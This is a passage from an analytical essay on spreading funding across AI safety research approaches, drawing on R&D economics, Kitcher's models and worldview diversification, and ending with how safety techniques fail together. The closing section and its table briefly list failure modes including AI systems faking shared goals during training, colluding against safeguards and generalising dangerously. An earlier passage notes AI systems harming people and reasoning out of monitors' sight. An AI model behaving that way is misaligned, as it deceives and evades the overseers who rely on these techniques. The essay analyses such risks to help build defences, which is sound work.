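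There are two reasons to doubt this would work in the pessimistic case. Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so the evidence might arrive too late. And a company that builds powerful models, partly to study them, would have to conclude that it should stop building them. It would help if some of the people looking for that evidence had no stake in the answer.

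### Parallel development

The economist Richard Nelson studied a similar choice for the US Air Force, which had to decide whether to develop several competing designs at once. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

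*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through an example that Nelson published in 1961. Each prototype of a new fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good, which has a 40 percent chance, or poor. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has at least one, and otherwise has to finish a poor one.

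With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. With two, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64 percent, and the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million, an expected saving of $2 million. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month of waiting, as Nelson did.

| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
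|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Five at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |
| Up to three, one at a time | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Building three prototypes at once is the best choice on these figures. But Scherer points out that Nelson overlooked the strategy in the last row, which is to build one prototype and start another only if the first is poor. This is the cheapest strategy in the table and also the slowest. It beats building two or three at once if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. The case for parallel work therefore depends heavily on how urgent the result is, and people who expect advanced AI soon have more reason to fund several approaches at once.

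A funder can also mix the two strategies. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5 percent chance of success, and the funder wants a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds within six periods. The cheapest plan is to run 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one works. This plan could take up to 60 projects, but the expected number is about 23. Running ten projects in every period would take about 24, so the exact schedule matters little. Starting all 60 at once would be much faster but cost more than twice as much.

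The development of the atomic bomb is perhaps the most famous real case. The United States initially supported five ways to produce the material for a bomb. In May 1942 officials expected each to cost about $100 million, so backing all five instead of one added about $400 million to the planned cost. Gaseous diffusion and centrifuges had looked best in December 1941, but the centrifuges proved intractable, and officials cancelled the planned plant in November 1942. The other four methods went into production. Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation together produced the uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The project also pursued two bomb designs, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki used the second, which relied on plutonium.

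A programme that had relied on centrifuges alone would have had no uranium bomb by 1945, so the extra routes were worth having, at least by the programme's own aims. The experts were also poor judges of which route to drop, since their ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The case doesn't fit the one-success model exactly, because two of the methods were used together. It is also a single famous success. Scherer says there is no systematic evidence on how widely organisations use parallel development, although he doubts that the best-known cases are unusual.

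In 1934 the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and chose five for further experiments. It could afford to try so many because making a compound cost little compared with building a factory to produce it.

AI safety meets some of Nelson's conditions. The uncertainty is large, and a few researchers with a modest budget can often test an idea. But in his example the Air Force learns after 20 months which designs are good, and even a poor design can be turned into a working aircraft. A safety technique may pass every test on current systems and still fail on more capable ones, and nobody can be sure that spending more on a poor technique will make it work. Running several projects side by side is less useful if their results don't show which one to develop.

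### Dividing scientists among methods

A central funder can decide to support several approaches, but scientists often choose their own. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked whether sensible individual choices can leave a scientific community worse off. He imagined chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray images offer a better chance of success than guesswork and model-building, so they all use X-rays. If model-building is the only method that works, they never find the structure.

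In his basic model there are N chemists, and n of them use method 1. Each method has a chance p of success if unlimited people work on it, and a number k determines how quickly the chance approaches p as people join. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the methods can't both work, so the community's chance of success is:

p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

The best division is the one at which another chemist would add equally to either method. Setting the two gains equal and taking logarithms gives:

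n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.1, and the methods have chances of 50 and 30 percent. The formula gives 12.6, so about 13 chemists should use the better method and 7 the other. That division succeeds 51.5 percent of the time, compared with 43.2 percent if all 20 use the better method. With only five chemists, however, all should use the better method. A small field may be right to concentrate even if a larger one with the same options should spread out.

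Kitcher then asked what would happen if the chemists cared only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method had an equal chance of getting it. A crowded method becomes less attractive because each chemist's share of the chance is smaller. Selfish chemists would settle with 16 on the better method and 4 on the other. They would succeed 49.8 percent of the time, close to the best result a central planner could achieve and well above the result if they all chose the better method.

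It does so less reliably when a method needs a critical mass of people. In Kitcher's second model, a method's chance of success rises slowly as people join, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose each method needs eight people to reach its full chance of success. A community of 20 chemists can staff both, which gives an 80 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent for the better method alone. But if all 20 start on the better method, each has a 2.5 percent chance of the prize, and a chemist who leaves to work alone on the other has only about 1.3 percent, so nobody leaves. If a laboratory of three moves together, each member's chance rises to about 3.2 percent, which gives them a reason to move. Kitcher concluded that laboratory directors who can move several people at once can make a community more flexible. A grant that pays for a whole team on a neglected approach might have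 the same effect.

The models assume that everyone knows how promising each method is and can recognise a correct answer. AI safety researchers often disagree about which methods are promising, and they may be unable to recognise a correct answer. Kitcher acknowledged that the exact probabilities were an idealisation, but thought scientists could often sense that a method was attracting too many people or too few. His historical examples are less exact than the models but perhaps more persuasive. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that continents couldn't move. A few geologists kept working on continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thought this was better for science than everyone giving up.

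Other philosophers of science have studied what happens when researchers learn from one another's results, often with the history of stomach ulcers in mind. In the first half of the twentieth century, doctors considered both acid and bacteria as possible causes. In 1954 a prominent specialist, Eddy Palmer, published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers abandoned the bacterial explanation. But Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 with a different stain, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel prize in 2005 for establishing its role in ulcers.

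In models of such cases, each researcher resembles a gambler with two slot machines that pay out at unknown rates. The researcher uses whichever method currently seems better, then sees the result and those of some colleagues. If everyone sees the same misleading result early on, they may all abandon the better method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities that share less information can do better in these models, because different groups keep trying different methods for longer. Researchers with very strong initial opinions have a similar effect. This variety helps when it lasts long enough to test the methods and then ends, but researchers who are both stubborn and poorly informed may never agree on the better method.

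Some modellers later argued that the advice to communicate less depends on particular assumptions, and that reducing contact between scientists is usually a bad idea. A funder can preserve variety in other ways, such as by paying for an unpopular method for a fixed period while everyone continues to share results.

Repeating a test protects a good method only if the repeats don't share a flaw. Three teams that all used Palmer's stain would probably have made the same mistake, so the field needs a variety of tests as well as a variety of approaches.

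### Moving resources as results come in

A funder can also use a small early investment to guide larger ones. In the example with H, the best pair of approaches, A and C, has a 50 percent chance of success. Suppose a preliminary study could show for certain whether H is true. The funder would choose A and B if it was, and rely on C if it wasn't. The overall chance of success would be half of 84 percent plus half of 40 percent, or 62 percent. A study that was right only 80 percent of the time would still raise the chance to 55.6 percent. If the study cost little, a funder who could afford only two full projects might gain more from it than from a third approach.

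Scherer adds that the type of learning affects the schedule. A funder has more reason to run projects in sequence if finishing one improves the prospects of the next, and more reason to run them at the same time if teams can help one another while they work.

Interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network, is a recent example of researchers shifting their effort. In 2023 Anthropic considered one kind, mechanistic interpretability, the best bet if AI safety turned out to be fairly hard but solvable. Researchers had hoped to match individual artificial neurons to concepts, and when that failed they looked for combinations of neurons instead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a breakthrough in 2023 brought tens of millions of dollars into the field. But by 2024 and 2025, methods that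 had worked on very simple systems were failing on real language models, and they generally did no better than simpler techniques on practical tasks such as lie detection.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems where it could measure its progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret. The team now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

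The team shifted some of its effort partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while translating a model's internal activity into text was turning out to be feasible. But Lindsey also stresses that the need for interpretability had changed. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss problems. AI systems had also taken harmful actions against real people and computer systems, and investigators wanted to know why. These changes would have given the team reason to shift some effort even if the original programme had been going well.

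The change makes sense for each team, but two leading teams have moved in the same direction within about a year. If they were right, the field has learned something and acted on it, but they could be repeating what happened after Palmer's study if they reacted to the same misleading results.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one much-studied image model were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, which left the model's size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 percent of them were. He presents his view as a working hypothesis, and being able to interpret individual neurons isn't the same as understanding how a large language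 model reaches a decision. But the possibility that he is right is a good reason for some researchers to continue with the older programme.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly to judging research by its expected near-term usefulness. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had worked them out. If the effects of the most important discoveries are that hard to predict, a funder who moves money to whatever shows early results will keep cutting the projects that might have led to them. That doesn't justify funding every slow project forever, but a funder could set aside a fixed share for research with no obvious application and judge it by whether it is producing new understanding.

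### How funders spread their money

The Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025, is a large example of spreading money across safety research. Its backers include the governments of Britain, Canada and Australia, charitable funders, and companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded more than £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The fund invited researchers from fields as different as computer science and cognitive science, and it offers computing resources, which academic researchers often lack.

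If most of the fund's sixty projects assume that future systems will work like current language models, those projects could lose much of their value together, as the approaches that depend on H do. Researchers from different disciplines may bring different assumptions, but they may also adopt the prevailing ones when they apply for a grant. To judge the portfolio, the fund would have to sort the projects by what must be true for each to succeed. It could then look for plausible assumptions that no project covers.

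Grant size involves a similar trade-off. Small grants let a fund try more ideas, but in Kitcher's second model, a method can look hopeless if too few people work on it. If a fund supported sixty teams that were each too small, all of them could produce disappointing results, even if several of the ideas were good.

Small grants make more sense if the fund can later give more to the projects that do well. Applications to the Alignment Project are currently closed, and the UK AI Security Institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer further academic grants. If those grants support the most promising projects from the first round, the £27 million will also have paid for information about where to spend next. If not, other funders will have to find the successful projects and pay for larger studies.

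## The case for concentrating on the highest expected value

Spreading £27 million over more than 60 projects sacrifices expected value if some of the projects are much better than others, because the money for the weaker ones could have gone to the stronger ones. Investors accept lower expected returns in exchange for lower variance. Critics of the portfolio approach in AI safety argue that someone who wants to minimise the probability of a catastrophe has no reason to make that trade, and should send each pound and each researcher wherever the expected reduction in that probability is largest.

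Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20 percent and a funder can afford one of two programmes. The first is certain to reduce the risk to 15 percent. The second has an even chance of reducing it to 5 percent and otherwise achieves nothing. The second is the better choice because it leaves an average risk of 12.5 percent. A catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so a lower overall chance of it is better even if the money may well achieve nothing. An investor choosing between uncertain returns, by contrast, might sensibly prefer the steadier option.

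*Worldview Diversification*, by the large American funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), makes the same point about giving in general, observing that philanthropy has no equivalent of going bankrupt. A foundation whose grants all fail has done no good that year, but it is not in serious trouble the way an investor who loses everything is.

A donor who avoids variance can also end up putting their own feelings ahead of the people they want to help. Suppose a donor can either take a 60 percent chance of curing both of two patients or cure one for certain, chosen by coin toss. A cautious donor might prefer the certain cure, but each patient would rather have a 60 percent chance of being cured than a 50 percent chance.

 

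The objection removes only one argument for spreading, though. Another is diminishing returns. In the earlier example of a funder who needs one success, a second approach that shared the first one's assumption added less than the first. So the two sides can agree on the goal and disagree mostly about how quickly returns diminish.

### How returns decide the split

Suppose a funder has 13 units of money for two research approaches. Putting x units into the first produces 3√x units of value, and putting y units into the second produces 2√y. The first approach produces 50% more value than the second for the same funding, but both have diminishing returns.

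At the best split, as with Kitcher's chemists, another unit would add the same to either approach. An extra unit adds about 3/(2√x) to the first and 2/(2√y) to the second. Setting these equal gives √x/√y = 3/2, so x/y = 9/4, and the funder should put 9 units into the first approach and 4 into the second. The table compares this split with others. It also shows what happens if returns are constant (3x and 2y), and if each approach follows the square-root formula but produces nothing with fewer than 7 units.

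| Units for the first and second approach | Diminishing returns | Constant returns | Minimum of 7 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 0 | 10.8 | 39 | 10.8 |
| 9 and 4 | 13.0 | 35 | 9.0 |
| 6.5 and 6.5 | 12.7 | 32.5 | 0 |
| 4 and 9 | 12.0 | 30 | 6.0 |
| 0 and 13 | 7.2 | 26 | 7.2 |

With constant returns, a funder should give everything to the better approach, as Markowitz said of an investor who cares only about expected return. With diminishing returns, the split matters little. An equal division loses only 2 percent of the possible value, and even a funder who mistakes the worse approach for the better one, and divides the money accordingly, does better than one who correctly identifies the better approach and gives it everything.

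If each approach needs at least 7 units to be useful, the conclusion reverses. A funder with 13 units can't bring both up to that level, so it should concentrate. With 26 units it could fund both, and a split of 18 and 8 would produce 18.4, compared with 15.3 from the first approach alone. The right choice again depends on the size of the field.

Critics of diversification think AI safety may still be at an early stage, where returns increase as more people work on an approach. Research is hard without colleagues working on the same problem, so the second and third person in a new area may add more than the first did. Safety research is also small compared with machine learning as a whole, and nobody knows how large an approach has to be before returns start to fall. Some safety techniques might reduce the risk only once they are fully mature. If maturing a technique takes a lot of resources,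 five half-finished techniques could be worth less than one finished one, and the field should concentrate on the technique that suits the most likely route to advanced AI.

The critics do accept that variety produces information about which approach is best, which is an expected-value argument too.

### Measured returns to research money

Karnofsky, in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, written when he was running Open Philanthropy, guessed that in causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much, once a cause was receiving tens of millions of dollars a year. Economists express this kind of relationship as an exponent:

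output = constant × funding^β

If β is 1, output rises in proportion to funding. Returns diminish if β is below 1 and increase if it is above 1. Karnofsky's guess corresponds to a β of 0.30. The square roots in the example have a β of 0.5, so ten times the money produces about 3.2 times the value.

Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, estimated β for 12,720 researchers in Québec. They compared the grants each researcher received between 1998 and 2012 with the articles he or she published from 2000 to 2013. When they included all the researchers, the estimates were far below 1, ranging from 0.08 to 0.32 depending on the field and the measure of success. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* reports a similar β of 0.33 for the number of articles by successful researchers at a leading American institution.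 The average quality of their articles fell slightly as funding rose, with an exponent of −0.11.

| Estimate | β | Effect of ten times the money |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's guess | 0.30 | 2.0 times |
| *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, articles | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
| Mongeon and colleagues, health, articles | 0.25 | 1.8 times |
| The same without outliers | 0.40 | 2.5 times |
| Mongeon and colleagues, science and engineering, articles | 0.32 | 2.1 times |
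| The same without outliers | 0.92 | 8.4 times |
| Mongeon and colleagues, science and engineering, top-cited articles | 0.24 | 1.7 times |
| The same without outliers | 1.22 | 16.6 times |

The agreement between the guess and the first measurements depends on outliers. In science and engineering, leaving out 60 of the 3,142 researchers raises β for articles from 0.32 to 0.92, and for top-cited articles it turns steeply diminishing returns into increasing ones. The outliers included the 20 best-funded people in the field, who had 22 percent of its money. These 20 had received about 40 times as much money as their colleagues and published about 5 times as much. Many were deans or heads of department, and Mongeon and colleagues suggest that some may have lent their reputations to applications while others did the research, which would partly explain the β of 0.32.

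The fitted curves still flatten when the team excludes outliers. Output mostly rose fastest below about 50,000 Canadian dollars a year in funding, and in science and engineering it began to fall above about 300,000. But these comparisons are between different people, so if better researchers attract more money, some of the extra output comes from their ability and the true effect of the money is smaller than it looks.

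Funding may also need to reach a minimum level to be useful. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) reports that the impact of Canadian researchers may not have changed with funding below roughly $16,000 to $25,000 a year, though the data were too weak to confirm this. Funding accounted for at most 28 percent of the differences in impact between researchers.

Choosing the right recipients may matter more than increasing total funding. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates how much more money would be needed under the present allocation to raise output as much as reallocating existing funds would. In the main calculation, guaranteed funding would have to rise by 210 percent. The model assumes diminishing returns for every researcher, so its results aren't evidence that returns diminish.

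All of these figures describe money per researcher, while the dispute in AI safety is about money per approach. A funder could put everything into one approach and still divide it among sixty teams. Mongeon and colleagues cite an older comparison of American universities in 11 fields, which found that the number of papers rose roughly in proportion to spending. This would be expected if returns diminish quickly for a single laboratory but slowly for an institution that can hire more people. The evidence therefore somewhat supports smaller grants, but hardly supports spreading them over different assumptions.

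### Bets that compound

Another argument for diversification is that gains and losses multiply over time. *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post addressed to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, describes an investment that each year has a 95 percent chance of growing tenfold and a 5 percent chance of losing everything. Its expected value is 9.5 times the stake. An alternative that is equally likely to return the stake or double it has an expected value of only 1.5 times the stake. An investor who maximises expected value therefore puts everything into the first investment every year. The investor's chance of having any money left after 100 years is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent.

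The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing how much to stake on such bets. Suppose a bettor stakes a fraction f of their wealth, wins with probability p and loses with probability q, and each unit staked earns a profit of b if the bet wins. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long series, a share p of the bets will win, so wealth typically grows per bet by a factor of:

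(1 + bf)^p × (1 − f)^q

Taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero gives the fraction with the fastest typical growth:

f = p − q/b

For the tenfold bet, b is 9 and the rule gives a stake of 94.4 percent of the bettor's wealth. That wealth then typically multiplies by about 7.3 each year, and the 5.6 percent held back is enough to start again after a loss.

Most bets are less favorable. The next table shows the results of 100 bets in a row, each with a 60 percent chance of doubling the amount staked and a 40 percent chance of losing it. The Kelly stake is 20 percent of the bankroll.

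| Share of wealth staked each time | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

A bettor's average final wealth keeps rising with the stake because a tiny chance of an enormous fortune dominates the average. Median final wealth is highest at the Kelly stake, and a bettor who stakes twice as much will probably end up poorer than they began.

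Correlation matters here too. If the bettor can make two such independent bets at once, the best plan is to stake about 19 percent on each, and typical growth rises from 2 to 4 percent per round. If the bets always win or lose together, the second adds no growth.

Maximising expected value is not necessarily a mistake. The Kelly rule maximises the average logarithm of wealth, so it suits someone who values each doubling of wealth equally. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* explains that someone who maximises expected wealth instead knowingly accepts almost certain ruin in exchange for a small chance of an exponentially large sum if the winning streak continues. Most people would find that absurd for their own savings. Whether it is absurd for someone giving money away depends on what happens to the winnings.

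A commenter on *Uncorrelated Bets* pointed out that most charitable bets don't compound. Unlike a successful investment, a successful health programme produces healthier people rather than money that can be staked again. Suppose a foundation receives $1 million of new income every year and spends it all on a project with a 95 percent chance of doing $10 million worth of good. After 100 years it will have done about $950 million worth of good, with a standard deviation of only about $22 million. Although the foundation stakes everything on one option each year, it never risks ruin, because a failure doesn't affect the next year's income.

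The response was that people and reputation do compound. Capable people and a good name attract more capable people, and both later bring in money and influence. A failure that damages a movement's talent pool or reputation can therefore reduce what the movement achieves for years.

A commenter on the post worried that too much of the movement's money came from technology and cryptocurrency, but also wanted it to produce five more donors like Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Another said that Bankman-Fried had set up a separate fund partly to avoid correlated bets. FTX then collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The movement lost a major source of money and part of its reputation at the same time and from the same cause.

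A risk-neutral funder can account for the risk of ruin without adopting the Kelly rule. Suppose a bold strategy has a 5 percent chance each year of ending an organisation and a cautious one has a 1 percent chance. The organisation can expect to last 20 years under the first and 100 under the second, so the bold strategy has to do more than five times as much good per year to have the higher expected value. A proper expected-value calculation would include the later opportunities lost to ruin, but the calculations that funders actually make may often leave them out.

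### Values without a common scale

So far, every option has produced the same kind of good. A large foundation also has to choose between preventing malaria, improving the lives of farm animals and reducing the risk of catastrophe, and people disagree about how to compare them. Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable moral and factual beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Worldview diversification means putting substantial resources behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible.

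His main example shows how unstable the comparison can be. In 2016, one estimate put the cost of saving a year of human life with malaria nets at about $100. Campaigns to persuade companies to stop using caged hens spared about 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life is 25 percent better for two years, that amounts to 100 hen-years per dollar, or one for a cent. The campaigns should then seem 10,000 times as effective as the nets to someone who values a hen's year as highly as a person's, and worthless to someone who thinks hens don't matter morally.

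A donor might see a 10 percent chance that hens count a tenth as much as people, and a 90 percent chance that they don't count at all. Averaging over these possibilities, the donor would still find the campaigns 100 times as effective. To maximise expected value, the donor would give everything to hens, rather than split the money, until returns fell dramatically, even though the 10 percent figure is little more than a guess.

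Karnofsky gave one argument for diversifying that works even if the worldviews' values can be compared. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one is five times as good as each of the others, and ten times the money does twice the good. If a tenth of the budget produces 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 in each of the others, spreading the budget equally produces 14 units and concentrating it produces 10. If returns diminish at the same rate throughout, giving the best worldview 53 percent of the money is better still, producing 15.7 units. If the best worldview is 100 times as good as the others, its ideal share is nearly 99 percent. So the argument supports substantial diversification only when the options are fairly close in value, and Karnofsky accepted that limit.

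His other argument applied to values that people can't compare at all. He imagined people with different values agreeing on how to use resources before they know who will have them. Suppose ten people each have an equal chance of receiving ten units of money, and each would spend it all on their own cause. Each cause then has a one-in-ten chance of getting 2 units of good, for an expected 0.2 units. If they agree that whoever receives the money will share it equally, each cause gets 1 unit of good for certain. Everyone would sign this agreement beforehand, even though the recipient's cause ends up with half the good it would otherwise have had.

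Coefficient Giving now thinks the best reason for worldview diversification is that values are hard to compare. It works with four worldviews, centred on global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals, and generally divides money among them according to how credible it finds each one. It concedes that this approach does not maximise impact by any single standard and that the philosophical position behind it is controversial.

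Spreading money across causes also has practical benefits. A foundation that already has expert staff in several causes can move money quickly if it changes its mind. Karnofsky added that a funder that backs one long shot may never learn whether its judgement is good, whereas ten long shots in different causes should produce at least one or two successes. Lower variance is therefore useful even to a risk-neutral funder, because it makes the funder's record easier to interpret.

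*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, by Nuño Sempere, criticizes the practice of giving each cause a fixed amount every year. Suppose a foundation does this for health and animal welfare. In the first year, excellent health projects go unfunded, and moving $1 million from animal welfare to health would gain 10 units of health and lose 2 units of animal welfare. In the second year, the excellent unfunded projects are in animal welfare, and moving $1 million back would lose 5 units of health and gain 3 of animal welfare. Over the two years, each cause would receive the same total as before, but the transfers would produce 5 more units of health and 1 more of animal welfare.

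The objection is powerful because it doesn't require comparing the value of health with the value of animal welfare. Both causes gain by their own standards, so even a foundation that declines to make that comparison has no reason to turn down such a swap.

A foundation can capture the gain by lending money from one cause's budget to another's. The borrowing cause may face an emergency when repayment is due, but a single foundation can enforce the terms. It also can't know in the first year what will happen in the second, so some loans will turn out badly. Sempere would prefer the foundation to estimate how much it values each kind of outcome and keep those values consistent. He thinks better estimates would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions, though he admits that estimates for speculative work on the long-term future are still very rudimentary.

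The objection applies to fixed shares, but not to every form of diversification. In 2016 Karnofsky described funding each cause until returns fell sharply or the money could clearly do more elsewhere, so the amounts could change. A year later the foundation proposed accepting an ordinary loss by one worldview's standards to take an opportunity that was exceptional by another's. Sempere considered that rule inelegant, but it would probably capture the largest gains that fixed shares miss.

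### One donor and a whole field

A donor with $1,000 should give it all to the approach where it adds the most, even if a foundation with billions should spread its money. In the example with 13 units, suppose other people have already put 10 units into the first approach and 3 into the second. Another unit would add about 0.47 to the first and 0.58 to the second, so the donor should give to the second. A small gift barely changes those figures, so all of it should go there. Diminishing returns lead the field as a whole to spread its money, and they also make the underfunded approach the best place for a small gift.

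Karnofsky didn't think worldview diversification made sense for someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year. Coefficient Giving says that smaller donors, and people with strong convictions, can reasonably focus on one area. Small donors who know a subject well may also find projects that a large foundation would overlook. If each gives according to what they know, the field as a whole ends up diversified even though each donor focuses on one area.

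Researchers are in a similar position. When they are split between two approaches in the best way, another person adds equally to either, so even a modest difference in ability should decide where someone works. Someone far more productive at interpretability than at anything else should probably do interpretability, even if the field already has slightly more people than is ideal.

This fails if everyone decides at the same time using the same information. Suppose 13 donors each have one unit to give, all see that the second approach is short of money, and all give to it. The field ends up with 10 units in the first approach and 16 in the second, worth 17.5. If they instead gave one at a time and could see the running totals, they would end at 18 and 8, worth 18.4. The loss is only 5 percent, but it would be larger if all the donors were also wrong about which approach was short of money.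 Advocates of diversification worry about this. A donor who concentrates should at least find out what the others are doing.

### The missing measurements

Funders would benefit most from knowing how much better the best approach is than the rest. At Karnofsky's rate of diminishing returns, they would give the favourite half the money if it were five times as good as the others, and almost all of it if it were a hundred times as good. Funders could ask researchers to estimate this advantage before making grants, then compare the estimates with the results. If the researchers disagreed about which approach was best, that would be evidence that no approach had a hundredfold advantage that anyone could identify in advance.

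Funders could also measure the returns to funding each approach. They could use a lottery to decide which proposals of similar quality receive money and how much, so that ability no longer explains the differences in output. If they also varied the total for each approach, they could see whether its tenth team adds as much as its second. The experiment would need many grants, and funders could easily miss a minimum useful scale if every grant was below it.

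Anyone testing the compounding argument would need to record what happens after failures. If an organisation's donors and staff stay after a grant goes badly, the gains and losses from its bets mostly add together, and it can be bold. If they leave, the results multiply, because each failure leaves the organisation with less to put into later bets.

Measuring output is harder. Papers and citations are easy to count, but the critics' argument is about the probability of a catastrophe, and a widely cited safety paper may not change that. Until researchers agree on which results make advanced AI safer, even a well-run lottery would show only which approaches produce more papers.

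## Whether AI safety methods fail together

Funders have to choose which safety methods to develop, but a company that trains an AI system can use several at once, an approach called defence in depth. OpenAI lists it among the core principles of its safety work, and Google DeepMind cites it when discussing misuse. As with the trading controls described earlier, how much protection this gives depends on whether the methods fail in the same circumstances.

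### What a common cause does to ten safeguards

Suppose a developer has ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. The chance of harm is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 percent if they always happen together.

Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. Suppose one condition disables every safeguard 1 percent of the time. For each safeguard to keep its overall failure rate of 10 percent, it must fail in about 9.1 percent of the remaining cases. If those other failures are independent, the chance that all n safeguards fail is:

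0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0909ⁿ

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.82% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

The second safeguard removes most of the risk. After the third, more safeguards barely reduce it, because the chance of harm can't fall below 1 percent while the common cause remains. Although the correlation between any two safeguards is only about 0.09, all ten fail together a hundred million times as often as a developer would calculate by assuming independence.

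Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time with a single technique that fails 1 percent of the time. If the ten fail independently, together they are far safer than the single technique. If they share the common cause, they are no safer, and if they always fail together, they are ten times as dangerous. A developer that accepts weaker methods because it has many of them could therefore end up worse off.

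### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai then asked which safety techniques are likely to fail under the same conditions. They chose seven ways to train or design a safe system and left out monitoring, safety tests and governance.

Three of the seven methods rely on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a system's answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI system judges them against a set of written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system, in the hope that the system will outperform its supervisor.

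In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weak AI systems to solve, and developers use the results to train stronger systems, then repeat the process. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and change them to influence the network's behaviour. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

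A failure mode, in Dung and Mai's definition, is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They considered seven:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the technique's cost, including any loss of performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Systems learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems collude with one another against the technique.
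- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A system that behaves well in training generalises from it in a dangerous way.

The argument for each of the 49 combinations draws on published results and on how the technique works. RLHF, for example, needs people who can recognise a good answer, so it is likely to fail once a system's abilities are far enough beyond theirs. Collusion between AI systems doesn't threaten it, because all the feedback comes from people. In the table, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable.

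| Technique | Cost | Capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
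| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

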